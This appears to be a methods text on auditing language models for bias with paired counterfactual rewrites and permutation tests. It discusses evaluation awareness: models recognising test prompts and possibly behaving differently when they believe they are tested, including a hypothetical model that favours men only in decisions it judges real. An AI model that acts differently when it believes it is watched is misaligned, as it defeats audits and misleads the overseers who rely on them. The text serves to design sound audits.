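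Models may encode whether a prompt is a test even when the prompt doesn't ask about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes clues that include multiple-choice questions, stiff, formal wording, and memorized questions from well-known tests.

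Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise tests, but not whether they behave differently in them. If a model does behave differently, comparing real inputs with synthetic ones gives misleading results. Suppose a model approves 60% of the applications it takes to be real and 70% of those it takes to be tests, and ignores politeness. If it takes 80% of rewritten applications and 20% of real ones for tests, it will approve 68% of the rewritten ones and 62% of the real ones. An auditor who had rewritten the applications to make them politer would wrongly attribute the 6-point difference to politeness.

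Changing a text's author can make it look more like a test. Li and colleagues took conversations from ordinary use and had six models write the chatbot's side. The choice of model accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed, when ideally it would account for none. Conversations written by Claude models seemed the most natural, even to models from other companies. Regenerating only the last few messages of real conversations did not remove the effect.

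A model may suspect that it is being tested because of the task or because of the environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates these two sources of suspicion by taking tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's everyday use of a coding assistant and running them in a test environment. Because the tasks are the same, any increase in suspicion over the original setting comes from the environment. An auditor of loan decisions could similarly run real, unedited letters through the audit's software.

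### Generating both versions

Comparing two twins of the same input, the control for generators that leave traces, removes most of these distortions as well. The two texts should differ only in the concept assigned to them:

1. Take a sample of real texts.
2. Have the same rewriter produce two versions of each, independently and from the same source. The instructions should be identical except for the concept, such as "the patient is a man" and "the patient is a woman".
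3. Run the network on both versions and subtract one output from the other.
4. Average the differences, then see how extreme this average is among those that result from swapping the labels "man" and "woman" within pairs.

The null hypothesis is that, for each source text, the network's output has the same distribution under both instructions. If this is true, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, and the p-value is exact. With six texts whose differences all have the same sign, p is 2/64, or about 0.031, because only two of the 64 possible labellings give an average as extreme.

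Under this null hypothesis, the network may respond to length, spelling and the style of generated text, as long as both instructions produce the same mix of them. The test can detect an effect, unlike an unpaired comparison with exact twins, because the two versions differ in the assigned concept.

RATE has this form, except that it rewrites one of its two texts twice and the other once. The pipeline of Arcuschin and colleagues also has this form, provided that adding a concept changes the rest of the text as much as removing it does.

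A rejection shows only that the instruction affects the output. If the rewriter describes women's symptoms in vaguer terms, the p-value can't separate the effect of that vagueness from the effect of gender. The auditor can look for such differences by hiding the names and gendered words, then checking whether a classifier can still identify which instruction produced each text. The auditor can also repeat the test with gender expressed by first name instead of pronoun and see whether the effect remains.

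A rewriter is unnecessary when the concept fits into a slot. In experiments that randomise names or prices in a designed prompt, only a word or a number changes, and the claim can be about exactly that change. In a related approach, Mayne and colleagues turned tables of real data, such as heart patients' records, into short texts and compared records that differed in at most two entries. They used real records because edits written by language models can be medically inconsistent. If two entries differ, however, the comparison doesn't show which one mattered. Two real letters or photographs are also rarely as similar as these records.

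The same design works for images. To test whether a smile affects a network's judgement, an auditor could have the generator draw a smiling and an unsmiling mouth in the same region. However, the two drawings may leave different traces.

A model may still detect that it is being tested when both versions are generated. If it rates both as equally likely to be a test, this can't create a false difference between them, but it can hide a real one. For example, a model that favours men only in decisions it classifies as real would treat both test versions alike, and the test would correctly find no effect on those inputs. To learn how the model behaves in ordinary use, the auditor needs source texts and a setting that the model can't distinguish from real use.
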